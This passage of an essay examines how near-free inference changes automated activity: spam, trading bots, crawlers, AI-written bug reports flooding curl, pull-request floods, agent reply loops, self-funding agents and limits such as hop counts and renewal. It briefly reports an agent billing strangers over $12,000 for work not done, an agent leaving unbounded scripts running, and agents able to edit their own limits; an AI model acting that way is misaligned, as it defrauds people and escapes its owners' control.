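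Supplying that much power to new sites is a serious construction problem that could delay the whole build-out. But electricity does little to limit a single agent. One session uses about 16 watts, similar to a bright LED bulb. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about four cents a day, so the owner of a working chip has no reason to refuse to run an agent because of its power bill.

### Who would go without?

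Chips are already scarce. In mid-2026, the heads of Alphabet and Amazon both said they couldn't meet demand, and Amazon's Andy Jassy expected this to continue in 2027, according to Tunguz's *There's not enough AI*. Both companies benefit from describing demand as strong, but rental prices also point to a shortage. GPU rents rose 48% in a year, and the cloud company CoreWeave raised prices by 30% to 50% on lease renewals.

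Token prices fell despite this scarcity because providers got more work out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference, a factor of about 1.8, came from hardware better suited to running agents. Wccftech reports that a GB300 supports 57.5 agents, compared with 1.4 on the older H200, and about 24 times as many per megawatt as the H200. Forkast gives a higher figure for the GB300, 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second.

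If better algorithms also keep cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year, as the MIT estimate suggests, and hardware capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, the number of agents that could run at that level would rise about 14-fold a year. Chip supply would then limit the use of a new capability for a year or two at most, unless demand grew just as quickly.

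Supply may even overtake demand. If AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Li and Bye calculate that the new hardware could bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion at current prices, even with only a fifth of it serving customers. If buyers spent only $1 trillion, sellers would have to cut prices by a factor of 2.6 to 5.3 to keep that fifth in use. Weak revenue would also make it harder to pay for more chips. The largest American cloud companies expect to spend $800 billion on capital projects in 2026, and they could cut later orders if spending on tokens stays flat.

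If a shortage did push up token prices, agents would first stop taking actions that were barely worth their cost, whether harmful or not. Many routine agents would keep running. If prices tripled, the half-hourly agent on GPT-6 Luna would cost 33 cents a day instead of 11, which most owners could afford. On GPT-6.2 Astra, it would cost almost $26 a day instead of $8.64. Some Astra owners would switch to smaller models, which need fewer chips, as others did when Anthropic ended flat-rate access for OpenClaw.

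In a chip shortage, a provider can also set quotas instead of raising prices. It would probably restrict flat-rate subscribers before customers who pay per token, because heavy use by subscribers adds cost without adding revenue. Neither measure would affect agents that people run on their own machines with open-weight models, though a shortage makes those people's next computer more expensive.

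## What happens when an automated action costs its sender almost nothing?

When an action costs its sender almost nothing, people send far more than recipients can handle. The recipient's attention or equipment then limits the volume, and recipients have to pay to protect it. Email spammers reached that point about twenty years ago, and trading bots, web crawlers and AI-written software contributions have followed. Few of these floods came from agents running on their own, but the senders faced the same choice an agent's operator faces when tokens become cheap.

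### Email spam

Postage used to limit how much advertising companies sent. Mailing a thousand letters cost between $250 and $1,000, as Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues noted in *Spamalytics* (2008), a study of how often spam leads to a sale. Spammers could buy delivery for less than $80 per million emails, which made an email at least 3,000 times cheaper to send than a letter.

If each sale brings a profit of $50, 25-cent letters break even when one recipient in 200 buys, while emails at $80 per million need only one buyer in 625,000.

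To measure the real rate, the researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers that criminals used to send spam. They changed the links in some of its messages to point to harmless copies of the advertised pharmacy site, then counted how many visitors tried to buy something. About 350 million pharmacy emails led to 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.5 million emails.

At $80 per million, those emails would have cost $28,000, or $1,000 per sale. Online pharmacies paid a commission of about 40% to 50%, so the average order would have had to be at least $2,000 to cover this. Storm's operators almost certainly paid much less than the retail price, since the owners of the infected computers supplied the electricity and internet connection.

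Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. Spammers were sending about 100 billion emails a day, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a summary of the paper by an editor of the journal that published it. That is about $5.50 in revenue per million emails. Sending that many emails at the retail price would have cost $2.9 billion a year, nearly 15 times the revenue.

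Rao and Reiley estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times spammers' worldwide revenue. The true ratio was probably higher, because the cost estimate covers only the United States. In a working paper from the same year, Reiley and Rao (2012) calculated that spam does about three times as much damage as car theft for each dollar the wrongdoer gains.

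People spent time deleting spam and missed important messages because filters had caught them. Email companies also needed more than five times the server capacity they would have needed without spam, according to a passage Hern (2012) quotes in *The economics of spam*.

Spam filters protected readers better than the cost of sending did. Email providers stopped the great majority of spam before it reached even the junk folder. But filtering also led spammers to send more. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 messages, a spammer has to send 100 times as many to make the same sales, which hardly matters when each one costs almost nothing. Kanich and colleagues describe how spammers turned to networks of infected computers when known senders were blocked, and varied every message when filters began examining the text. Shutting down senders reduced the volume directly. According to Conversable Economist,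 the removal of one large spammer in 2009 cut the world's email traffic by a third.

An AI model can now write a different message for each recipient at about the price spammers once paid for delivery. On GPT-6 Luna, reading 200 tokens about the recipient and writing 100 costs 0.007 cents, or $70 per million messages. That is about 13 times what the average spam email earned in 2012, so personalised spam needs a much better response rate to be profitable. A 13-fold fall in price would close the gap, which would take one year at Roodman and Bye's average rate, but about five years at the 1.7-fold annual decline that Gundlach and colleagues found for the least capable group of models. A fraud that earns thousands of dollars from each victim can already afford personalised messages, and a spammer can already afford to have the model write one template to send to everyone.

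### Trading bots on cheap blockchains

Blockchains charge a fee for every transaction, so they show how much a very small price can affect activity. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep synchronized, and its fees depend on gas, a measure of the computation each transaction needs. Base and OP Mainnet are networks built on the Ethereum blockchain to make transactions cheap, with fees as low as about a cent.

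Low fees attracted bots that look for price gaps, buying a digital coin on one exchange and selling it for more on another. These networks hide pending transactions to protect users from traders who would jump ahead of them, so the bots can't see opportunities in advance. Instead, they blindly send transactions that each check prices on dozens of exchanges and trade only if they find a gap.

Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) describes a bot that failed about 350 times for every success. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from the order in which a network processes transactions.) One of its successful trades earned 12 cents and cost 2 cents in fees. If that profit was typical, the bot made money as long as its average attempt cost less than about 0.03 cents. The bot used roughly 130 million gas for each success, 650 times the 200,000 or so that a direct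 trade would have needed.

Other users bore most of the cost. On OP Mainnet, bots of this kind used about 57% of the gas and paid about 9% of the fees. In a February 2025 sample from Base, they used 56% and paid 14%. Per unit of gas, everyone else paid about 13 times as much as the bots on OP Mainnet and about 8 times as much on Base. The bots' constant demand also kept fees higher, and every computer that stores the full ledger had to process their failed attempts.

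Adding capacity did little for ordinary users at first. Total use of Base rose from 15 million to about 26 million gas per second between November 2024 and February 2025, but use by everyone except the bots stayed at about 12 million. The bots' share grew from a fifth to more than half. Other use began to grow again after February. Flashbots links this to a fall in speculative trading, which would have left the bots with fewer price gaps to exploit. The bots seem to have taken as much capacity as their profits could pay for.

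A flood like this doesn't need many senders, either. Two operators accounted for more than 80% of the bot spam on Base.

Flashbots, a research group, recommends a solution of the kind it develops itself, an auction in which bots bid openly for their place in line. It also defined spam roughly, as any transaction that checked prices at least four times and moved no coins. This definition misses some kinds of bot and would be easy to evade. But the gaps between gas used and fees paid are so large that a better definition would probably not close them.

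### Web crawlers

AI companies' crawlers copy web pages to train models and to answer users' questions. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. People mostly read popular pages, which Wikimedia copies to servers near its readers. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which its central data centres have to supply. Wikimedia's bandwidth use for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024.

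In May 2024, one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes from Read the Docs, a site that hosts software manuals, which cost the site more than $5,000 in bandwidth. Both organisations responded by blocking or slowing the heaviest crawlers.

### AI-written bug reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data, with around 30 billion installations. A small team of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the software, checks every report of a security flaw. From April 2019 the project offered a bounty for valid reports. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, writes that it paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each.

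For years, more than 15% of reports to curl's bug bounty program turned out to be real. By July 2025, about 5% were real and about 20% were AI slop, meaning unchecked, low-quality AI output, according to Slashdot's *Curl Creator Mulls Nixing Bug Bounty Awards To Stop AI Slop*.

A 5% chance of receiving $1,150 is worth about $57 to the sender. Sun and colleagues measured a cost of $0.27 to $1.24 for having a model complete a software task, so finding and writing up a supposed flaw might cost about a dollar. At that price, a sender breaks even if one report in about 1,150 succeeds.

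Curl's maintainers spent hours checking each AI-generated report, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026). If a check takes two hours and one report in twenty describes a real flaw, checking takes an average of 40 hours per real flaw.

In January 2026 the curl project received seven bug bounty reports within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*. It ended the bounty at the end of the month to remove the incentive to submit such reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, decided against charging reporters a fee.

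Money probably wasn't the whole explanation. Figures from HackerOne, which hosted the bounty, showed that reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Some people also want the credit. One reporter spent months trying to get an official vulnerability number for a minor curl bug, and the organisation that settles such disputes contacted curl three times before rejecting the request.

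Stenberg wrote in his weekly notes for February 12, 2026 that reports had become less frequent after the bounty ended. But curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so he couldn't tell which change was responsible. The project returned to HackerOne in March, without the reward, and was soon receiving more reports than ever.

| When | Reports | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
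| Before 2025 | | More than 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than one a day | About 15% |
| First week of August 2026 | Seven | One of the seven |
| November 5, 2026 | 45 in one email | 11% |

The spring figures come from Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* and his *curl up 2026 summary*. By spring, nearly every report showed signs of AI, but the reports were detailed and much more often right. Stenberg wrote in autumn that slop had been "practically gone" since spring.

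The better reports made more work for the maintainers. If two reports arrive each week and 5% describe real flaws, the team finds about one real flaw every ten weeks. With seven reports a week and a rate of 15%, it finds about one a week and still has to check six others. For each real flaw, the team writes a fix, works out when the problem first appeared and publishes an advisory. In May, Stenberg was spending almost all of his working days on this, and his wife had become worried about his hours.

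### What curl did next

The curl project refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers felt immediate relief, went back to reviewing new features and took holidays. Paying customers still had support during the closure, but no company signed a new contract to get it. Stenberg concluded that curl's commercial users weren't worried.

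He feared a rush when reporting reopened. At the May rate, at least 30 reports would have been waiting. According to his notes for August 8, 2026, seven arrived in the first week, a normal number for a week. Some reporters may have sent their findings later, and others may have lost interest or turned to other software. Security teams he belonged to at other projects saw no slowdown in July. The pause in reporting seems to have permanently prevented some reports, though one month at one project is weak evidence.

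A longer closure could have been dangerous. On September 15 a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's automated scanner, reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and released the next version two weeks early.

The number of reports kept rising, so since October 26 curl has made people report minor vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers a little more time to use a flaw before the fix comes out. He has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Each official vulnerability makes security teams around the world check and update their software, which is work that neither the reporter nor curl has to do.

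### Pull requests

Other projects have had the same problem with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, explains in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (2026) that the problem arose because pull requests have become very easy to write but still take a person about as long to review.

Developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month on GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million by mid-2026. But a merged request is one that a project accepted, so most of this growth is work that somebody wanted. Estimates of the unwanted part are rougher:

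- A Linux Foundation survey found that about a quarter of incoming pull requests may be AI slop, as Rudra (2026) reported in *Red Hat Funded a Report*. The largest projects were hit hardest, and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*.
- Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, counted only the requests that maintainers had flagged as slop. These increased in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Only 14% of their authors disclosed that they had used AI.

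Slop may not have declined since the peak in May, because maintainers may have stopped bothering to label it. They also applied some labels only because they felt the text looked like AI.

At least one project, the open-source data-querying software Apache DataFusion, had its worst months later. It had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October, according to *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026). The number of accounts making their first contribution each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

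Lamb, who helps maintain DataFusion, used to review every newcomer's pull request carefully, because the effort of writing one was a sign that the author cared about the project. GitHub similarly says that when contributors sent code to mailing lists, the effort involved kept out most people who weren't seriously interested. Like the cost of inference, this effort was a safeguard that nobody designed, though it also kept out some people with good ideas.

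Open source maintainers now set deliberate limits on outside contributions. In February 2026 GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). It later added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, and those an AI agent opens for someone count towards that person's cap. By November projects could also restrict who opens issues, the posts in which users report problems (Chiang, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, 2026).

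A cap on open requests makes contributors choose their best ones, so they again do some of the sorting themselves. A maintainer of AutoGPT, an agent program, told GitHub that the cap had made the team want to review pull requests again. But the cap applies to each project separately, so it doesn't stop someone from sending one request to each of hundreds of projects. GitHub is still looking for a way to catch that. Lamb found several accounts that had sent requests to more than 20 projects in 30 days.

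Some maintainers have gone further. The drawing tool tldraw no longer accepts outside pull requests, according to *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026). Lamb now plans to spend his review time on people who use the software (*My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, 2026).

### Did agents cause these floods?

People directed most of these automated actions. Criminals controlled the Storm network, and the trading bots followed fixed rules without AI. Stenberg writes that all of the hundreds of recent reports to curl involved AI to some extent, but a person with an account usually decided to send them.

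Many pull requests written by agents are also started by people who want the credit. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) describes how someone can try to impress employers by asking Claude to list interesting projects, find problems in them and submit fixes. The sender never has to use the software. Lamb suspects that most of DataFusion's new pull requests came from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no checking by a person.

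The batch of 45 reports curl received in November was closer to autonomous work, because Anthropic's scanner had found the supposed flaws and emailed them automatically. But curl had signed up for the service, and Stenberg passed the reports to the team over several days to soften the impact.

Cheap computing doesn't lead to a flood of automated actions unless somebody wants what they bring, such as a sale, a trade or a line on a CV. Agents can reduce the effort that remains after the price has fallen, because a person who would never have written 12 pull requests in an evening can ask for them in one sentence.

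### Can recipients use cheap AI too?

The same fall in prices helps recipients. GPT-6 Luna can read a 5,000-token bug report for 0.05 cents, or a thousand of them for 50 cents. If AI could also judge the reports reliably, recipients could handle a flood of them for about as little as the senders spend.

AI already does part of this work well. Curl's maintainers use it to check incoming code, and Stenberg says it often catches problems they would otherwise have missed. Projects can also use it to find flaws before outsiders do. Curl's team worked through 809 possible problems from two AI scanners in 2025, and about 15% of them led to fixes, according to Stenberg's notes for October 17, 2025. By May 2026, AI scans had led to between 200 and 300 fixes.

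The software company Vercel went further with its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. By late June, the project had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. MacManus says a team of agents now sorts the submissions, reproduces the bugs, and writes and reviews fixes. In this kind of system, a person still decides whether to accept a change.

AI is much less reliable at deciding how serious a flaw is. Of the 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner reported to curl, the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. Curl's stricter standards explain part of the low rate. But in an earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model, before Stenberg described any tightening of those standards, only one of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities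 was real.

These tests measure how well models find flaws, and sorting other people's reports may be easier. But the hardest part for curl's maintainers is often deciding whether a real bug is dangerous, and they would be unwise to leave that decision to a model that classifies so many ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

Email spam was easier to filter than the reports curl receives. Most recipients never want an advertisement for pills from a stranger, so a provider can throw away millions of messages without much thought. Curl can't discard a report just because AI wrote it, since some of these reports describe real dangers. Even in January 2026, when slop was at its worst, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

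### How the cost moves to the recipient

As the cost of an action approaches zero, senders take almost every action that has any value to them, whatever burden it places on others. The number of actions that get a response then depends on how many the recipient can handle.

Suppose A reports arrive each week and the recipient can handle R. If A is larger than R, the backlog grows by A − R every week, and at most a fraction R/A of new reports get attention. A maintainer who can review five reports a week can handle all of them when four arrive, but only a quarter when twenty arrive. If nobody can tell good reports from bad ones in advance, the good ones wait as long as the bad ones.

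When a report costs almost nothing to produce, a longer queue barely discourages senders, even though it makes each attempt less likely to succeed. If curl had been able to read only a quarter of its reports in 2025, the expected reward per report would have fallen from $57 to $14, still far more than the dollar or so it might have cost to produce one. The people most likely to give up are those who put real effort into their reports, since they lose the most when nobody reads them.

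When machines process what arrives, recipients can respond by adding capacity. Email companies bought more servers and better filters, and readers rarely see the spam that still arrives. This favours large organisations, which can spread the cost over many users. Reiley and Rao found that this advantage had helped to concentrate email among a few providers. Blockchains also added capacity, but on Base, trading bots used up most of the increase for several months.

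A maintainer's judgement is much harder to expand, so open-source projects have mostly chosen to hear from fewer people. GitHub acknowledges that this places a heavy burden on honest newcomers. Dealing only with known contributors does not make a project safe, either. Chiang points out that the malicious code in two serious attacks on open-source software, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from accounts that other developers already trusted.

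## What stops an agent that is cheap enough to leave running?

An agent that costs a few cents a day usually runs until a person turns it off or it reaches a preset limit. Agents left running are a separate problem from floods of spam or bug reports, because one agent can run for months while sending very little. Researchers have also tested whether agents can earn enough to pay for their own computing, and so far almost all of those agents have lost money.

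### Why agents can keep replying to each other

Agents that answer messages automatically can keep one another busy with nobody else involved. Suppose each message prompts m replies on average. The first message leads to m replies, those lead to m² more, and so on, so the expected number of messages in the chain is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

as long as m is below one. A chain averages 5 messages when m is 0.8 and 20 when m is 0.95. When m is one or more, the sum has no finite value. Two agents that always answer each other exactly once have an m of one, and their conversation never ends by itself.

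A small change can be enough to cross that threshold. If four agents share a chat channel and each answers a quarter of the others' messages, each message draws an average of m = 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 replies, and a chain averages four messages. Adding a fifth agent that replies at the same rate raises m to one.

The formula doesn't include token price, though an operator might let agents answer more messages when tokens are cheap, which would raise m. Once replies are automatic, price ends a chain only if someone notices the bill or a budget runs out.

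In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of OpenClaw agents misbehave. One researcher deliberately started a chain of messages between two agents, Ash and Flux, by telling them to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents designed a protocol for coordinating their work, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

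Other attempts to start a loop did not last. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, it stopped after about three minutes. In another test, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code to compare, but it resolved the confusion within about six minutes.

When a researcher asked the agent Ash to monitor a file that changed with every check, Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. The researcher then asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly described the waste but left both scripts running. Simple scripts like these don't call a language model, so no token price would have stopped them.

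Loops also start by accident. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by one Claude agent, with a second Claude agent as its chief executive. Staff sometimes woke to find that the two had chatted all night and drifted from business to "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually fixed this with firmer instructions, which correspond to a lower m in the model.

Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely used OpenClaw's timers to pursue a goal without explicit instructions, even when told to act autonomously. The agents usually asked a person what to do next. The timers were faulty for part of the study, which may explain some of this.

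### Expensive loops and cheap ones

The best-known runaway bill comes from GetOnStack, a company whose agents did market research. According to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), the system cost $127 a week at first but ran up $47,000 over four weeks because agents got stuck in a conversation loop that nobody detected for 11 days.

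tianpan.co's *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug* (2026) explains why the loop was hard to see. Two agents kept passing the same request to each other. One agent's count of transferred requests and the other's count of received requests rose together, so both looked productive, and no error or alarm occurred. TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents, gives a different version, in which one agent produced analysis and another kept asking for more.

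The story calls for some caution because GetOnStack later developed a product for running agents safely, so it benefits from a frightening example. The weekly bills in one retelling ($127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400) also add up to only about $25,700, though the reported total may include other costs.

The loop between Ash and Flux lasted almost as long and cost very little. Even if all 60,000 tokens were output tokens, billed at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million, they would have cost $3. The count seems too low to include the instructions and history that an agent rereads at every turn, but reading a hundred times as many tokens on GPT-6 Luna would still have cost only 60 cents. The researchers knew about this loop because they had created it, whereas an ordinary owner would probably have missed it.

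A large bill doesn't guarantee that a company will discover a runaway loop quickly, since GetOnStack's ran for 11 days. Somebody has to check the bill, and many companies seem to do so late. freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, cites a 2026 FinOps Foundation survey in which 73% of enterprises said AI had cost more than they projected.

People can also notice a loop by reading the messages. Before the planned test, the owner of Ash and Flux saw them replying to each other, panicked and shut Flux down. But a user had been prompting them every few messages, so the conversation would probably have stopped on its own.

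If prices fell by a factor of 13 a year, GetOnStack's $47,000 loop would cost about $278 two years later, and the system's normal bill would be 75 cents a week. Someone glancing at the monthly total might miss the loop. An alarm that compares each week's use with the week before would work as well as it does now, because the loop would still multiply use by the same factor.

### Could an agent pay for itself?

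An agent can run indefinitely without anyone else's money if

income per day ≥ cost of inference per day + other costs per day

Falling token prices lower the income an agent needs to cover its inference. An agent that runs every half hour on GPT-6 Luna costs 11 cents a day, or about $40 a year. The same agent on GPT-6.2 Astra would cost more than $3,100 a year.

As part of an artificial life project, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026, *OpenLife*) gave six agents $600 each and no assigned task. An agent that spent its whole balance would stop, and none earned enough to keep going. After the researchers began paying each agent an allowance of $15 a day, the agents' total activity fell. The researchers also changed other parts of the system during the study, so the allowance may not explain the whole drop.

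On day 85, an agent called sami earned $5 when a stranger bought a short book it had compiled from its essays. This was the first income any of the agents had earned outside an assigned task. Masumori and colleagues attribute the poor earnings partly to the agents, which were much better at solving problems people gave them than at finding profitable ones on their own. They also found that the internet offers agents almost no way to earn money, since websites expect a human to sign up.

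*79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife's post on the agent's blog, describes the difficulty in more detail. Two publishing sites closed the agent's accounts, and a job market for agents rejected all its bids. The $50 came from one contract to build a bot. An AI wrote the post, and its figures don't match the paper's, so they are only a rough guide. The $2,370 is a daily budget of $30 multiplied by 79 days.

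Still, $50 over 79 days is 63 cents a day, nearly three times what an agent that runs every half hour costs on GPT-5.6 Luna. One $5 book sale in 85 days is about 6 cents a day, roughly half the cost on GPT-6 Luna. A cheaper model might not have won the contract or written a book that anyone wanted. But an occasional small sale could nearly cover the cost of an agent this cheap to run.

How soon an agent could break even also depends on what happens to its income. If its costs fall by a factor of f each year and its income falls by a factor of g, the time to break even is

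ln(cost now / income now) / ln(f / g)

years, provided f is larger than g. For an agent that costs $2,370 and earns $50, this gives:

| Costs fall each year by a factor of | If income stays the same | If income halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.7 | 7.3 years | Never |

An agent's income could well fall as inference gets cheaper, because its competitors also become cheaper to run. A customer has little reason to pay $50 for a bot that their own agent can build for 50 cents. Ordinarily, sellers who can't cover their costs leave the market, which keeps prices from falling much further. Hobbyists who pay their agents' bills for fun can stay and hold prices below cost for a long time.

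The money agents bring in can also fall as their novelty wears off. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* reports that a group of agents raised $510 for charity, down from about $2,000 a year earlier, although the newer agents were much more capable. People had been the main donors. This time they could no longer join the agents' chat, and an AI fundraiser was less of a curiosity. Donations are a poor stand-in for wages, but they show that greater ability doesn't automatically bring in more money.

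### What agents have earned in business

Experiments with stronger models and larger budgets have gone no better. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. They earned no revenue in 72 hours. They used about $2,800 of inference, or $133 per agent per day, and spent $360 on other things. Almost all chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight.

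Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier test in which GPT 5.6 Sol took over a simple phone app for 24 hours. The model read 320.7 million tokens and made 1,129 tool calls. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

In a longer trial, the research company Andon Labs gave each of four models a radio station and $20. Barrett Media (2026) reports that the stations took in a few hundred dollars in total over roughly six months. Even $400 would be about 55 cents per station per day. The one real sponsorship was worth $45.

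The newest test used some of the strongest models available. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, but made no sales. Some of the other businesses found customers, including a service for same-day funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three days is too short to judge a new business, and the rules banned unsolicited messages, so these agents might do better with more time.

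Cheaper tokens would not have saved most of these businesses, because they had other expenses. Astra spent $65 per business on advertising. In the seven-model test, purchases averaged about $17 per agent per day. If token prices fell 13-fold, inference would drop from $133 a day to about $10, and purchases would become the larger cost.

Anthropic's office shop is the main exception. After a bad start, it began to make money and rarely had a losing week. But its customers were Anthropic's own staff, people stocked its shelves, and the agents still needed a great deal of human help. The published profits may also leave out the cost of inference.

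An agent could also pay for its inference through fraud. In the seven-model test, an agent running on Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided all the invoices immediately. If the recipients had paid a tenth of the total, that would have covered the agent's share of the inference bill about three times over. Agents' honest earnings may therefore be a poor guide to how much one could collect by cheating.

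For now, lack of demand limits self-funding agents more than token prices do. An agent with no customers can't cover even 11 cents a day. But that is little enough that a cheap agent could earn it by luck, and its owner might not care enough to check whether it did.

### Limits that work at any price

With older models, an agent stuck in a loop would eventually stop by accident. According to TinyFish, it would fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once, and crash. Windows then held about 8,000 tokens and now hold 200,000 to more than a million. An agent that starts with 2,000 tokens and adds 500 at each step would fill the old window in 12 steps, but would take almost 2,000 steps to fill a window of a million. Programs that shorten the history as they go, like Codex, may never fill it.

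Developers can set a turn limit, which stops an agent after a fixed number of steps. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, allows 25 tool calls, or 200 in its Max Mode. A turn limit is useful when nobody has defined what counts as finished. freeCodeCamp illustrates this mistake with three lines of code that run an agent forever. But a turn limit doesn't measure progress. GPT-5.6 Sol took an average of 28.4 steps on software tasks that it solved at extra-high effort, so a limit of 25 would have interrupted many successful runs.

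A time limit has the same weakness. In *What happens when an AI agent gets stuck in an infinite loop*, two tasks given to an agent called Julius failed after exactly 600 seconds, at least one because the agent was stuck in a loop. The limit stopped that loop without anyone's help, but ten minutes would be far too short for the engineering tasks in *OWE-Bench*, which ran for up to 18 hours.

Both rules fail if the agent, or the program around it, can start again. Tech for Dev's *400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight* describes a loop that kept opening new sessions. Each session loaded tens of thousands of tokens before doing any work, but stayed within its own budget. At 30,000 tokens a session, it would take more than 13,000 sessions to use 400 million tokens. Limiting the rate of requests only slowed the loop. A budget for the whole account, or for all the work that came from one original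 task, would have stopped it.

The 400 million tokens used in such a night would have cost $4,000 at $10 per million input tokens with no caching, but they cost $40 on GPT-6 Luna.

An expiry date suits agents that run on a timer. OpenClaw's default half-hourly schedule has no end date. If it expired after a week, a forgotten agent would wake at most 336 times. That would cost about 76 cents on GPT-6 Luna, so the expiry date would stop the agent long before the bill worried anyone. The expiry date also has to cover anything the agent has started, since Ash's two scripts would have kept running after Ash stopped. An expiry date can do harm when the job matters, for instance if an agent that checks a company's backups stops without telling anyone.

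A hop count is a better fit for agents that message each other. Each internet packet carries a number that every router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the number reaches zero. An agent's reply could carry a similar count of the replies before it. With a limit of 20, Ash and Flux would have stopped after 21 messages.

A hop count limits the length of a chain of messages but not how many replies each message gets. If every message prompts two replies, a limit of 20 hops allows 2,097,151 messages. A limit of five allows 63, so agents that talk in groups need a low limit. Every agent also has to pass the count along. The count restarts at zero when an agent writes a new message about the same subject, or when it replies through a chat service that doesn't record which message the reply answers.

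Any of these limits should sit in software that the agent can't edit. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could change their own instruction files, and Masumori and colleagues let their agents set how often they woke. An agent can ignore or change a turn limit written in its own instruction file.

The most direct way to stop forgotten agents is to require a person to renew them. The agent runs for, say, a month and then stops unless its owner confirms that they still want it, whereas an agent paid for automatically by card keeps running after its owner forgets about it. If owners are equally likely to lose interest on any day of the month, an unwanted agent runs for another 15 days on average under monthly renewal.

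Renewal takes some attention, but not much. If it takes 30 seconds and the owner's time is worth $20 an hour, each confirmation costs about 17 cents, while waking an agent every half hour for a month on GPT-6 Luna costs $3.24. An owner with 100 agents would spend 50 minutes a month on renewals and might start approving everything without reading it. To reduce this work, the software could ask only about agents whose work nobody has opened since the last renewal.

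## Can a price per action be put back?

At the rate Roodman and Bye measured, a fixed dollar budget for inference buys 13 times as much work of a given standard after one year and 169 times as much after two. If an owner gives an agent $10 a day to limit it to 1,000 actions, the same $10 would pay for 169,000 actions two years later. To keep the limit at 1,000 actions, the owner would have to cut the budget by about 19% every month.

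It is hard to know how much to cut the budget as prices fall. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, or 25 to 100 over two years. If prices fell 25-fold and the owner cut the budget 169-fold, the agent could do only about 15% of its original work. A limit on the number of actions avoids this problem, because 1,000 messages a day is the same limit at any token price.

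*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers giving agents their own currency, which people might exchange for a computing budget or a "real-world action budget". Cheaper tokens would not enlarge such an action budget. But if owners could buy as much of the currency as they liked, how much their agents did would again depend on money. Tomašev and colleagues accept that regulators would have to control the exchange.

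The alternative is to charge for each action as well as the inference. Blockchains have done this with some success because they can refuse any transaction without a fee. Puzzles and charges for web crawlers have worked less well, and the main proposal for taxing tokens would barely slow the fall in price.

### What a one-cent charge would stop

Suppose three agents each want to send a short message. Writing each one with GPT-6 Luna costs 0.007 cents, and somebody adds a one-cent charge per message.

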